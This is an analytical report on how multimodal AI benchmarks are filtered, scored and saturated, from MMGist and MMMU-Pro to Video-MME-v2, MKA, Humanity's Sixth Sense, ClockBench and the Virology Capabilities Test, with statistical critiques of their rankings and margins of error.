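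Luck led Asadi and colleagues to remove many sound questions when they cleaned MMMU-Pro. Asking each question eight times reduces the effect of luck but doesn't eliminate it, because a model may make the same blind guess every time. If all five models did that on a four-option question, at least three would be right about 10% of the time.

The second filter removed saturated questions, which weak and strong models alike nearly always answer correctly. Twelve models from five companies, ranging from cheap to flagship, answered each question eight times with the image. On 49.7% of the original 23,250 questions, more than 90% of the answers were right. The second filter removed only 4,954 of these questions because the first had already removed the rest, about 57%, which models could answer without the image.

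The last filter targeted faulty questions. None of the twelve models ever solved 695 of the original questions, and human checkers found that 27.8% of these were defective. Yuan and colleagues also looked for warning signs such as models agreeing on an answer that differed from the key. Five models then judged the flagged questions in two rounds, and human experts reviewed those that at least three had called faulty. This removed 1,569 questions. Only about 193 of the unsolved questions were defective, so for most faulty questions, at least one model had matched the answer key.

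The remaining 7,262 questions make up MMGist. The share of questions kept ranged from 15.7% for MMMU to 96.0% for ZeroBench, a small set of visual puzzles designed to be extremely hard.

Yuan and colleagues then compared 27 models on the full pool and on MMGist. The average score fell from 62.0% to 41.7%, but the order of the models hardly changed. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.98. Relative to the average score, the spread between models grew by 78%.

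### If the ranking barely changed, what did the filtering gain?

The clearest gain is in computing time. Running one mid-sized model, Qwen3.5-27B, on all 18 benchmarks took 775 GPU hours. MMGist has 69% fewer questions, but it probably saves less than 69% of the time because the harder questions that remain tend to need longer answers.

The 78% figure overstates how much better MMGist separates models. It is the increase in the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the scores divided by their average. The standard deviation of the published scores rose only from 9.6 to 11.5 points, about a fifth. The rest of the increase comes from dividing by a lower average.

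A larger gap in points doesn't necessarily make a comparison more reliable. Suppose that on a test of 1,000 questions, model A alone answers 60 correctly and model B alone answers 40, so A leads by 2 points. Removing 500 questions that both got right doubles the lead to 4 points. But McNemar's test, which uses only the questions on which the models differ, gives a statistic of 3.61 in both cases, just short of the 3.84 needed for significance. Dropping saturated questions makes a benchmark cheaper to run and its leads look larger, but it adds no evidence about which model is better.

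The filter also removes some useful questions. Twelve models each answer a question eight times, giving 96 answers, and the filter discards the question if nine or fewer are wrong. If one model fails all eight attempts and the other eleven always succeed, 92% of the answers are right, so the filter discards the question even though it clearly separates that model from the rest. It keeps a question that all the flagship models solve and all the cheap ones fail, although that question can't show which flagship is best.

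Removing the other two kinds of question makes a score on MMGist depend more on the images and less on mistakes in the answer key, so the score is more meaningful even if the ranking of models stays the same.

### Does a correlation of 0.98 say anything about the top five?

It says very little. The rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is how many places each one moved. With 27 models, the order of the top five could be completely reversed and the correlation would still be 0.99, as long as the other 22 kept their places. The first and fifth models would each move four places and the second and fourth two, so Σd² would be 40 and ρ would be 1 − 240 / 19,656 = 0.988.

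The 27 models ranged from 39.7% to 77.3% on the full pool, and almost any large set of questions would put models that different in roughly the same order. The correlation mainly shows that MMGist still separates models small enough for a phone from flagships.

The individual scores are more informative. The top four models kept their order, and first place's lead over second grew from 2.9 to 5.1 points:

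| Model | Full pool | MMGist | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.3% | 65.2% | 1st, unchanged |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 74.4% | 60.1% | 2nd, unchanged |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 73.6% | 57.7% | 3rd, unchanged |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 71.5% | 54.3% | 4th, unchanged |
| GPT-5 | 70.0% | 49.8% | 5th to 8th |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 69.6% | 54.1% | 6th to 5th |

GPT-5 led three models by 0.4 points on the full pool but trailed all three on MMGist, by as much as 4.3 points. Which model places fourth and which places fifth depends on how the scores are averaged. Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite is 0.2 points ahead when every source benchmark counts equally, but Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a point ahead when every question counts equally.

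These results are weak evidence about the best models at the end of 2026. The strongest Anthropic and OpenAI models in the comparison were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5, the latter released in August 2025. Commercial models with adjustable reasoning effort ran on medium.

Experiments with text benchmarks confirm that close rankings are fragile. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, rescored models on the half of each benchmark's questions that least favoured any model family, such as Llama or Qwen, after accounting for ability. The new rankings correlated closely with the old ones, but on four of the five benchmarks, 31% to 47% of pairs from different families that had been within one point of each other swapped places. With random halves, typically 11% to 25% did.

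### Do today's models bias the set?

Using models to select a benchmark's questions can lower those models' scores. Li (2026) explains how in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, using the example of BigCodeBench-Hard, which keeps coding tasks that fewer than half of a panel of models solve. Suppose a panel has eight models and three of the other seven solve a task. If the last model fails, the task stays and counts against it. If the last model succeeds, the task is removed and the model gets no credit. A model's own vote on which tasks to keep can therefore never raise its score on the final set, provided the same answers are used for selection and scoring.

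Li measured the effect with random panels drawn from models evaluated on BigCodeBench. With eight models on the panel, a member scored 4.07 points lower than it would have if an outside model had replaced it on the panel. With 96, the penalty was 0.39 points. For panels of eight, the penalty fell to 1.24 points when Li scored members on answers to a differently worded prompt that wasn't used in the selection. When half the panel came from one family, other models in that family also scored 0.66 points lower than they did with a more varied panel.

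If the penalty worked the same way for MMGist's twelve-model panel, it would be about 3 points, more than the gap between second and third place. This estimate is rough because MMGist uses a much higher threshold and Li studied no image benchmarks. The rank changes don't show a consistent bias either. The four models from OpenAI and Anthropic fell nine places in total, but Google, Alibaba and ByteDance also had models on the panel, and their models mostly held their places or rose. GPT-5 may have fallen because the filters removed many questions that depend on knowledge, where it is comparatively strong.

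The bias matters more for comparisons across generations. Some questions may have been selected because older models got them wrong, while a new model's errors played no part in the selection. The new model's lead may therefore look larger than it would on fresh questions. Filtering can also narrow the range of scores. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) describes two language tests on which, after filtering with a strong model, every model scored between roughly 35% and 45%, so a few answers were enough to change the ranking.

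Filtering probably doesn't shorten a benchmark's life much. The full pool and the filtered set contain mostly the same sound questions that the best models still miss, so both should run out of such questions at about the same time. They include about 500 questions that none of the twelve models solved and that reviewers didn't find defective. Those 500 can't separate today's models, but better models could still gain points on them.

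Filtering doesn't keep the benchmark useful for longer either. MMGist's top score is 65%, compared with 77% on the full pool, because filtering removed easy questions without adding hard ones. Yuan and colleagues expect some of the remaining questions to become saturated and suggest repeating the filtering with newer models. Each repeat would start a new series of scores that can't simply be joined to the old one.

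### Choosing a small set of informative questions

Item response theory offers a more precise way to choose questions than a fixed threshold. The slope *a* in its S-shaped curve is the item's discrimination, and if lucky guesses are ignored, the information a question gives about a model is

information = a² × p × (1 − p)

where *p* is the model's chance of answering correctly. A question that the model has an even chance of getting right gives a² × 0.25, while one it gets right 98% of the time gives a² × 0.02, about a thirteenth as much. The most useful questions are those at the edge of a model's ability, so the best set for a strong model differs from the best set for a weak one.

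In *tinyBenchmarks*, Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) used this theory to shrink several text benchmarks. They report that 100 selected questions are enough to estimate a model's score on MMLU, which has about 14,000 questions.

Uebayashi, Masui and colleagues (2026) adapted the approach to images in *Evaluating Cross-Modal Reasoning Ability and Problem Characteristics with Multimodal Item Response Theory*. They gave 24 models each question with both image and text, with either one alone, and with neither. They then estimated each model's general ability, its ability with images, its ability with text, and its ability to combine the two. To test the method, they mixed real questions from MMMU, MathVista and SEED-Bench (a general test of image understanding) with an equal number of broken ones, made by swapping images or text between questions.

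On MMMU, a simpler version of the method chose 3% of the questions and produced a ranking that correlated 0.9 with the original. On SEED-Bench, 1% was enough for the full method. MathVista needed 30%. These tests again included models of very different strength, so the high correlations don't show that so few questions could rank the leading models.

The method's estimate of how much a question requires combining image and text also reflects the models more than the question. Uebayashi and colleagues had nine crowd workers answer 200 questions per benchmark with the image, the text or both. The estimates correlated weakly with the workers' results on SEED-Bench (0.35), hardly at all on MMMU and slightly negatively on MathVista. The workers' errors may partly explain the mismatch, since they got only 23% of the MathVista questions right even with both image and text. The method in *Are Multimodal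 Benchmarks Really Useful?* also analyses the content of each question. It agreed with human labels of what a question requires 61% of the time, against 56% for Uebayashi and colleagues' method and 25% for random choice.

Choosing questions carefully may matter less than it seems. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared eleven methods for estimating a new model's full score from at most 50 questions, using 19 benchmarks. One of the best picked questions at random and used older models' results to learn how scores on them relate to the full score. This cut the average error by 37% compared with averaging the 50 answers, while the best tinyBenchmarks method cut it by 30%. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, did better still by choosing questions that predict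 the total score without duplicating one another, but their method struggled when few older models were available.

These savings are least reliable for the best models. When Zhang and colleagues fitted prediction methods on weaker models and tested them on stronger ones, most methods did no better than the plain average of a random sample. Even a 37% reduction in error isn't enough to rank the leaders. For a model that scores 80%, the average of 50 random answers is off by about 4.5 points, so the reduced error would still be almost 3 points, while only 1.7 points separate first and fifth place on Vals AI's MMMU-Pro leaderboard. Small subsets are useful for tracking a model during training or sorting a large field, but ranking closely matched leaders requires all the questions they disagree on.

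### Scores for separate skills

A single average can also hide differences between models that the questions do reveal. Yuan and colleagues report MMGist scores for seven skills, and these are the results for four models:

| Skill | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3.6-Plus | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths and science | 61.2% | 62.6% | 46.1% | 41.5% |
| Expert knowledge | 70.2% | 64.4% | 60.9% | 54.1% |
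| Visual logic | 40.4% | 34.9% | 25.8% | 27.2% |
| Visual perception | 75.4% | 67.3% | 58.5% | 62.4% |
| Diagrams and text in images | 82.3% | 68.7% | 58.6% | 73.4% |
| Spatial understanding | 79.7% | 79.3% | 63.6% | 68.2% |
| Medical images | 58.0% | 50.0% | 46.6% | 41.8% |
| Average of the seven skills | 66.8% | 61.0% | 51.4% | 52.7% |
| Average of all questions | 68.0% | 62.0% | 52.9% | 51.5% |

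GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite have almost the same overall score, and which one is ahead depends on how the scores are averaged. But GPT-5 is about 7 points better on expert knowledge and 15 points worse on diagrams and text in images. Someone choosing a model to read scanned forms would learn much more from the diagram and text score than from either average.

Visual logic has by far the lowest scores. When the filters were applied, the average across all 27 models fell only from 31.1% to 22.5% on visual logic, but from 72.9% to 40.3% on expert knowledge. A question pool that mixes the two can therefore look nearly solved because of its knowledge questions, even though models still do poorly on its logic questions.

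Separate scores for each skill also show where extra reasoning helps. When Yuan and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of five models from low to high, the average score rose by 10.2 points on maths and science but only 1.5 on visual perception. The overall gain was 3.8 points, which understates the improvement in maths and science and overstates the improvement in visual perception.

Dividing a test into skills leaves fewer questions for each. If MMGist's seven categories were the same size, each would have about 1,040 questions, and a lead would need to be around 3 points to be reliable, even when comparing the models question by question. Qwen3.6-Plus's 1.4-point lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro in maths and science could therefore be due to chance. The skill labels are also crude, because MMGist assigns them to whole benchmarks. Every MathVista question counts as maths and science, including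 those a model gets wrong because it misreads a number in a chart.

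## What makes some benchmarks last longer than others?

Some benchmarks stop separating the leading models within months of release, while others still separate them after more than a year. Removing saturated questions doesn't lengthen a test's life, because it adds no hard ones. The broadest evidence on what does lengthen it comes from Akhtar and colleagues, who compared 60 text benchmarks, aged 1 to 114 months, to see which properties were associated with saturation.

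### What 60 text benchmarks show

Akhtar and colleagues found that 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, scoring 0.7 or more on their index. They then fitted a regression, which estimates the effect of each property while holding the others fixed. A benchmark's age and its number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation.

The evidence linking a benchmark's age to saturation is weak. Among benchmarks released in the previous two years, 42.9% were highly saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. If each age group had about 20 benchmarks, the standard error of that 12-point gap would be about 16 points. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that the trend isn't statistically significant. They also measured each benchmark only once, so they didn't observe how long any took to saturate. Benchmarks drawn from developers' reports had to appear in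 at least five reports, which probably excluded tests that developers dropped after models quickly solved them.

The effect of size is partly built into the index, which uses the number of questions to estimate the error in a score. If the first and fifth models score 90% and 88%, the index is 0.97 for a benchmark with 200 questions, 0.75 for one with 20,000 and 0.40 for one with 200,000. More questions do make a small lead more reliable, but that follows from the arithmetic and doesn't depend on the study's data.

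The other comparisons were between groups of benchmarks:

| Property | Groups | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private test data | 4 private, 56 public | no measurable difference | only four private tests |
| Open-ended answers | 31 open-ended, 28 closed | no measurable difference | the paper is inconsistent about whether the groups are similar in age |
| Several languages | 16 multilingual, 44 English-only | multilingual tests less saturated | they are 16 months younger on average |
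| Questions built from templates | 14 with, 46 without | no significant difference | small group with templates |
| Known quality problems | 40 with, 20 without | tests with problems more saturated | they are about 21 months older on average |

Akhtar and colleagues conclude that private test data doesn't prevent saturation, but four private tests are too few to show this. Even the best possible result for private data, with none of the four highly saturated, would not have been statistically significant at the usual 5% level. It would have a 7% chance of occurring if private tests saturated at the same rate as the rest.

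Tests written by experts were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of a similar age, but the two groups differ in age overall, and experts may just write harder questions. ARC-AGI lasted for years because models made little progress on its puzzles, but they nearly solved its successor in a year and a half.

Since the study left out multimodal benchmarks, only the arithmetic of test size certainly applies to them. Their useful life also depends on whether models may use image tools, which matters less for most text tests. On Chartography, for example, tools close most of the gap between Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5, so the same questions can separate two models under one set of rules but not under another.

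### How long did MMMU-Pro last?

MMMU-Pro appeared in September 2024, ten months after MMMU. Its filtered questions and extra options made scores much lower, but at first they didn't help separate the best models. GPT-4o led Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 0.8 points on MMMU and trailed it by 1.0 on the ten-option MMMU-Pro, and both gaps were far too small to be reliable. The new version mainly left room for better models to score higher.

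Later models did score higher. On Vals AI's four-option version, Gemini 3 Pro beat the previous record by 4.3 points in November 2025, more than the roughly 2.4 points needed for a reliable lead. By February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro was 1.5 points ahead of GPT-5.2. The test could therefore identify a clear leader for between 14 and 17 months. After that, it was still useful for comparing generations of models until Vals AI retired it.

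### Video-MME and its successor

Fu and colleagues released Video-MME in 2024. Its successor, *Video-MME-v2* (April 2026), argues that video benchmarks are becoming saturated and that high scores on them no longer match what models can do in practice. It also objects to marking every question separately, because a model can then earn credit for lucky or inconsistent answers.

The new test has 800 videos with four questions each. Every question has eight answer options, which lowers the expected score from random guessing to 12.5%. The videos average 10.4 minutes and almost all are under 20, while some in the first version last an hour, so the extra difficulty has to come from the questions. Over 80% of the videos date from 2025 or later, and the team avoided famous films and popular channels so that models were less likely to have seen the material in training. That protection will weaken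 as developers train on newer data.

The headline score is based on groups of four questions. In some groups, the questions test one skill in different ways, and the score is the square of the share answered correctly, so a model that gets two of the four right scores 25% instead of 50%. In the other groups, each question is a step towards a conclusion, such as working out that a character has faked their own death. Correct answers after the first mistake don't count.

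Gemini 3 Pro led at launch, far behind the human experts. These are the scores with sound or subtitles:

| | Accuracy | Group score | Score on same-skill groups | Same-skill score predicted from accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 94.9% | 90.7 | 91.7 | 91.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.1% | 49.4 | 50.8 | 49.3 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 60.5% | 43.3 | 43.7 | 42.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 61.1% | 42.5 | 44.9 | 43.3 |
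| Qwen3.5-397B, thinking | 55.9% | 39.1 | 39.0 | 37.4 |
| GPT-5 | 55.6% | 37.0 | 37.4 | 37.1 |

The last column assumes that getting one question right makes a model no more or less likely to get the others in the group right. If a model's accuracy is *p*, its expected score on a same-skill group is then

expected score = p² + p(1 − p) / 4

This simple formula comes within 2 points of every score, even though the accuracy figures cover both kinds of group. The group score therefore adds little information beyond accuracy.

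The team also divides each model's group score by its accuracy and treats the ratio as a measure of robustness. The ratio is about 75% for Gemini 3 Pro and 40% for the small model LLaVA-Video-7B. But the formula predicts 75% and 43% from their accuracies alone, so the ratio is mostly another way of stating accuracy. Squaring also widens the apparent gap between Gemini 3 Pro and people from 29 points to 41.

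Plain accuracy was enough to separate the leaders in April 2026. Gemini 3 Pro was 5 points ahead of Gemini 3 Flash, which would be a reliable lead even if each model always got all four questions about a video right or all four wrong. Gemini 3 Pro led even though the team had used it to find and remove questions that could be answered without the video. Li's work on filtering suggests that this should have lowered its score slightly.

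The comparison with GPT-5 is less fair. GPT-5 received 50 frames per video, while Gemini received one frame per second. Qwen3.5-397B scored 30.6 with up to 64 frames and 39.1 with up to 512, so some of GPT-5's 12-point deficit may come from receiving fewer frames.

### Does refreshing the questions help?

Akhtar and colleagues recommend refreshing questions regularly or rotating hidden subsets, since developers can tune their models to a fixed test. The best-known example is LiveCodeBench, a text-only benchmark that keeps adding new problems from programming contests, according to Artificial Analysis. The company has nevertheless retired it. New problems stop models from relying on memorised solutions, but if they are no harder than the old ones, models that are better at programming will solve them too.

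Multimodal tests such as MMBench-Live use changing questions to try to stay ahead of training data. A refresh can remove points that models gained from leaked questions, but it can extend the test's life further only if the new questions are harder. Each refresh also starts a new series of scores.

Humanity's Last Exam has had a one-off revision. Artificial Analysis lists HLE-Diamond, a refined and updated set of 1,000 questions, 272 of which include an image. A cleaner set can raise the highest achievable score, but on the 272 image questions, two models scoring near 50% would need total scores about 8 points apart to be told apart.

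### Four ways to make a harder test

The classic reasoning benchmark is text-only, takes an expert a few hours at most, is easy to grade, and stays within what human experts can do. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) argues that this design is obsolete and that designers must give up at least one of these features.

The easiest change, in this view, is to add images. Epoch AI's staff bought a piece of IKEA furniture, laid out and labelled the parts, and gave models a photo and the instruction manual. They asked the models to identify the step in which each part was first used. The top models scored around 40% in May 2026. Epoch AI had no proper human baseline, but its light experiments suggested that people could do the task in well under half an hour.

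Another option is to use longer tasks, as OSWorld 2.0 does. The new version leaves more room for improvement than OSWorld-Verified, but it has far fewer tasks, so its scores are less precise. The standard error of Claude Fable 5.1's score for fully completed tasks is 4.7 points, compared with 1.8 for a score of 86% on the older test.

Designers can also set tasks that people can't do, or that have no best possible answer. Epoch AI's examples are unsolved mathematics problems with solutions a program can check, and optimisation tasks such as making numerical software run faster. None of these needs images. A multimodal version could build on ARC-AGI-3's efficiency score but keep awarding points for beating the human panel, so that the human level would no longer be the top of the scale.

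The last option is to include work that is hard to grade, such as reports and slide decks, as Google DeepMind has done.

### Grading finished work

The Multimodal Knowledge Agent benchmark (MKA) has 200 tasks from ten sectors, including construction, healthcare and finance. *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026) describes one task in which the model uses two flow charts to trace staff moving between 15 departments, then ranks the departments in a spreadsheet. Each task comes with 2 to 45 files, such as floor plans, circuit diagrams and X-rays, and 88% of the tasks require the model to produce a finished file.

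Experts wrote a list of criteria for each task, 71 on average, and gave each criterion a weight from 1 to 5. A separate AI agent running OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna opens the finished files and decides whether each criterion is met. The score is the weight of the criteria met divided by the weight of all the criteria. On a sample of 50 tasks, the grader agreed with human experts 96.2% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 99.8% of the time. The grader rejected 2.1% of the criteria that experts had passed, which would put the highest achievable score near 98%.

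Singh and colleagues also tried to keep easy criteria out of their headline score, Climb. They ran four older models three times each and excluded every criterion that every model met in at least two of its three runs. That removed 6,396 of the 14,284 criteria. The four newer models each met over 95% of the removed criteria.

| Model | All criteria | Climb criteria only | API cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
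| Claude Fable 5.2 | 73.3% | 56.6% | $35.28 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 71.9% | 54.3% | $5.63 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 71.0% | 53.0% | $10.29 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 69.3% | 50.2% | $6.03 |

The headline scores are far from the ceiling, yet the test couldn't separate the top three models when it launched in November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 leads Gemini 4 Carbon by 2.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.9 to 5.5. By Akhtar and colleagues' definition, the top of this leaderboard was already stagnant at launch. The test did show that GPT-6 Astra was behind both Fable 5.2 and Carbon.

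Leaving out the easy criteria widened the gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra from 3.9 points to 6.3, but it also raised the margin of error on Fable 5.2's score from 2.5 points to 3.6. As with MMGist, the lead grew without becoming much more reliable.

Partial credit makes benchmark scores much more precise. If each task were simply right or wrong, a score near 50% on 200 tasks would have a margin of error of about 7 points, roughly twice what Singh and colleagues measured. Even with partial credit, 20 tasks are too few to compare models within one sector. Artificial Analysis' *Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA) benchmark* (2026) lists a leading model for each of the ten sectors, but a score on 20 tasks would have a margin of error of around 11 points, so many of those leads may be due to chance.

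A low score doesn't necessarily mean that models have poor vision. When Singh and colleagues took away the tool that lets Gemini 4 Carbon view images, its headline score fell by only 5.9 points. The model worked around the loss by writing programs to measure drawings and by redrawing pictures in text characters. This recovered some of the information from clean technical drawings but failed on photographs and medical scans, where scores fell by 34 to 72 points in the cases the researchers examined.

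### Are image tests still easy to make hard?

Epoch AI's furniture result predates Claude Fable 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4, so current models may score well above 40%. Tools could also help, since enlarging the photo and the manual's small drawings might raise scores as much as enlarging images did on Chartography.

Other results support part of the argument. In November 2026, designers could still make a multimodal test, MKA, on which the best model earned little more than half of the headline points. Chartography without tools was also still hard for Claude Fable 5.1 in September.

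A test that is hard at launch won't necessarily last. Epoch AI suggested that ARC-AGI and other video-game tests might also fit its recipe for multimodal benchmarks. ARC-AGI-3 still separates the leading models, but by November top scores had already covered most of its range. Such tests probably saturate sooner because they are easy to grade, which also makes them easy to train for. Grading with rubrics makes a test harder to train for, though developers can also train against an AI grader.

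### The cost of a longer life

A durable test takes a lot of expert time. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, gave the example of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, on the organization's podcast. GPQA appeared at the end of 2023 and, in Burnham's view, did not become saturated until two years later, even though reasoning models had arrived in the meantime. Its makers had paid several experts to review each question and had checked that specialists in other fields found the questions hard.

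Video-MME-v2 took 12 annotators and 50 reviewers more than 3,300 hours, or about an hour per question. MKA took 3 to 8 hours per task, or 600 to 1,600 hours in total, before a second expert reviewed the work. Even that effort wasn't enough to rank the top three models. If Claude Fable 5.2 is 2.2 points better than Gemini 4 Carbon, the test would need about 860 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or roughly 2,600 to 6,900 hours of writing. Running each model several times would reduce some of the error without new tasks, but Singh and colleagues ran each model only once.

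Running the tests has also become expensive. At the prices Singh and colleagues report, one run of MKA costs about $7,100 with Claude Fable 5.2 and $1,100 with Gemini 4 Carbon, not counting the grader. Artificial Analysis measured slightly different costs, at $31.97 per task for Claude and $6.29 for Gemini. Running all of MMMU-Pro costs a few hundred dollars at most, although it has almost nine times as many questions.

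Human baselines add to a benchmark's cost when tasks take days. For a benchmark based on the card game Earthborne Rangers, Epoch AI recruited 15 people in the summer of 2026 and paid them $30 an hour for up to 60 hours each. The baseline could cost $27,000 before bonuses, and it covers only the game's introductory segment.

Benchmark developers can add labour more easily than they can gain time. Epoch AI's Tom Adamczewski built MirrorCode, which tests whether models can recreate existing programs without seeing their source code, and many of its early tasks were saturated before its release. He roughly guesses that AI tools doubled the speed of the work, but models were improving in the meantime.

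Burnham advises starting with a handful of tasks from the hard end of the planned range and testing current models on them before building the rest. This can take little effort, as when Burnham's team made the furniture test at a staff retreat. If models solve the trial tasks right away, the designers have lost a few days instead of six months. Burnham adds that a benchmark that models saturate on release is still useful, because it replaces a vague impression of their abilities with a measured result.

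## Does a near-ceiling score mean the ability has been mastered?

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it reported that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of mathematics problems that can take specialists hours or days. On *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, a set of questions about everyday pictures and video clips, the model got 53.6% right, while ordinary adults got 93.1%. A very high score on a test people find hard doesn't guarantee a good score on one they find easy.

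### Easy for people, hard for models

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* has 522 tasks, 288 with an image and 234 with a silent video clip. Each question asks about something the scene implies but doesn't show, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones, or why a person stops running after a bus. The researchers, from Scale AI and Elorian, removed questions that could be answered by zooming in on part of the picture and questions that need special training. Models reply in their own words. Another model, Claude Opus 5, compares each reply with a list of required points, and a reply that misses any of them counts as wrong.

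Most of the 25 models got less than 40% right. They did worst on questions about people's intentions and social roles, averaging 24.4% against 34.1% on the other three kinds. Video was harder than still images for 23 of them. When the researchers removed the images and clips, GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 53.6% to 6.6%, and most of that 6.6% came from guesses on questions with two possible answers. Text shortcuts therefore explain very little of its original score.

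The researchers also sorted 8,573 wrong answers by cause. They attributed 53% to perception, such as misjudging a size or the direction something faces, 41% to wrong inferences about what the picture leaves out, and only 5% to bad logic. The line between the first two groups is debatable, because the researchers counted the most common single cause, missing a decisive visual clue (21%), as an inference failure. Counting it as a perception failure would raise perception's share to about three quarters.

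Models do better when they can look again, as we would expect if their trouble is mostly in seeing. The researchers ran models on 388 of the tasks inside agent software that let the models inspect the material over many steps. Claude Opus 5 rose from 30.8% to 51.3%, and the best combination, GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex, reached 59.3%. The software reduced most kinds of mistake by a fifth or more. Depth errors, in which a model takes two things that overlap in the picture to be next to each other in space, barely changed, going from 102 to 101.

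Annotators wrote 3,466 tasks, and the human score of 93.1% covers only the 522 that passed three rounds of review. Reviewers had to agree unanimously on each answer, which excluded questions on which sensible people disagree and so raised the human score. The 40-point gap is real for these tasks, but it probably overstates the gap on a random sample of everyday scenes.

ClockBench is a narrower example. Its *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* page lists four kinds of question: reading the time (or noticing that the clock shows an impossible one), adding or subtracting time, rotating a hand, and converting to another time zone. The published scores are all whole numbers of clocks out of 180, so the headline figure seems to count one question per clock. If so, a score near 50% has a standard error of almost 4 percentage points.

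The top score has risen since GPT-5.4's 50.6% in March 2026. Illingworth (2026), in *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs*, gives 66.7% for the best model in September 2026, compared with 13.3% at the launch a year earlier. That comparison slightly overstates the rise. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock* also gives 13.3% for the best model at launch, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 89.1% for people, but the later leaderboard lists the same model at 18.9% and people at 90.7%, so the clocks or the scoring must have changed. Measured from 18.9%, the top score rose about 48 points in a year.

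### Will the gaps last?

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* describes intuitive visual reasoning as a capability on which scaling has brought limited progress. The main evidence is that more reasoning effort on the same model gains little. Its own table of results looks less discouraging when the models are put in order of release:

| Model family | Score of each version, oldest first |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 4.8: 23.5%; 5: 30.5%; 5.5: 44.6% |
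| GPT Sol | 5.6: 30.0%; 6: 31.2%; 6.1: 46.6% |
| Gemini Flash | 3.5: 32.6%; 3.6: 31.9%; 3.7: 39.8%; 3.8: 41.6% |

Claude Opus nearly doubled its score between May and September 2026, but OpenAI's small model, Luna, did not improve. It scored 21.6% in version 5.6 and 21.0% in version 6, so whatever helped the larger models did not automatically help the cheaper ones.

On the log-odds scale, where steady progress makes a straight line, Claude Opus would need about another year at that pace to reach 93.1%. The projection for ClockBench is similar. The best model would match people around the middle of 2027 at the past year's pace, or towards the end of 2027 at the slower pace of the last six months. These dates rest on two or three scores each, with margins of error of several points, and forecasts for multimodal benchmarks have missed by more than that. But the scores look more like the lower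 and middle parts of an S-curve than a plateau.

Models have already closed some gaps of this type, or most of them. Examples include the games of ARC-AGI-3 and Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, which asks models to turn about 20 photographs of an apartment into a floor plan and scores the plan from 0 (random) to 1 (perfect). Gemini 4 Carbon and people are tied at 0.586. Matching people on this test is still far from mastery, because people also scored far below 1.

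The leaderboard for *Humanity's Sixth Sense* has already changed slightly. By late October 2026, Scale Labs ranked Gemini 4 Argon first with 55.4%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 53.6%. Each score has a margin of error of about 4 points, so their order could easily be due to chance. Newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra, whose first benchmark results appeared in November, may score higher.

Models still struggle with expert images as well as ordinary ones. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) tests whether models can interpret scientific images, with tools for running code and inspecting the pictures. Gemini 4 Carbon led in November, getting 64% of the 161 tasks right on all three attempts. Many models solved a similar number of tasks at least once, and the leaders stood out mainly by solving them every time. MMMU-Pro scores usually come from a single attempt per question, so a score of 90% can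 include answers that would change on another try.

The difficult tests probably have in common that they require looking closely at the image, rather than that they cover the same subject. A model with a great deal of knowledge can answer nearly half of MMMU-Pro without the pictures, but knowledge helps much less with questions about a photograph of a particular clock or street.

### When a safety decision depends on the score

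A misleading score on most benchmarks leads to a poor choice of model, but the stakes are higher for the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which measures practical knowledge that could help with misuse as well as legitimate research. Götting and colleagues released it in 2025. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *An Expert Virology Benchmark*, it had 322 questions combining text and images. The questions ask models to troubleshoot laboratory work, and the developers, mainly from SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, intended them to be hard to answer by searching the internet.

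Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on the test's questions in their own sub-fields, according to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. Models passed that mark in 2025, and TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development* page lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 48%.

The models scored more than twice as high as the specialists but still missed half the questions, so VCT was not saturated at that point. Epoch AI found that scores on most public multiple-choice tests of risky biological knowledge had quickly approached the maximum, and named VCT as the exception among the three used most often. VCT's ceiling is hard to estimate because the average expert answers fewer than one in four questions correctly, so few people can check the answer key.

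TakeOverBench picked the test because the major laboratories share it through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, which makes their results easier to compare. But the results aren't always comparable. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers only the 107 text questions in a 279-question version, leaving out the 172 that need an image, and warns readers not to treat the result as a score on the whole test. A score on 107 questions would have a margin of error of about 9 points.

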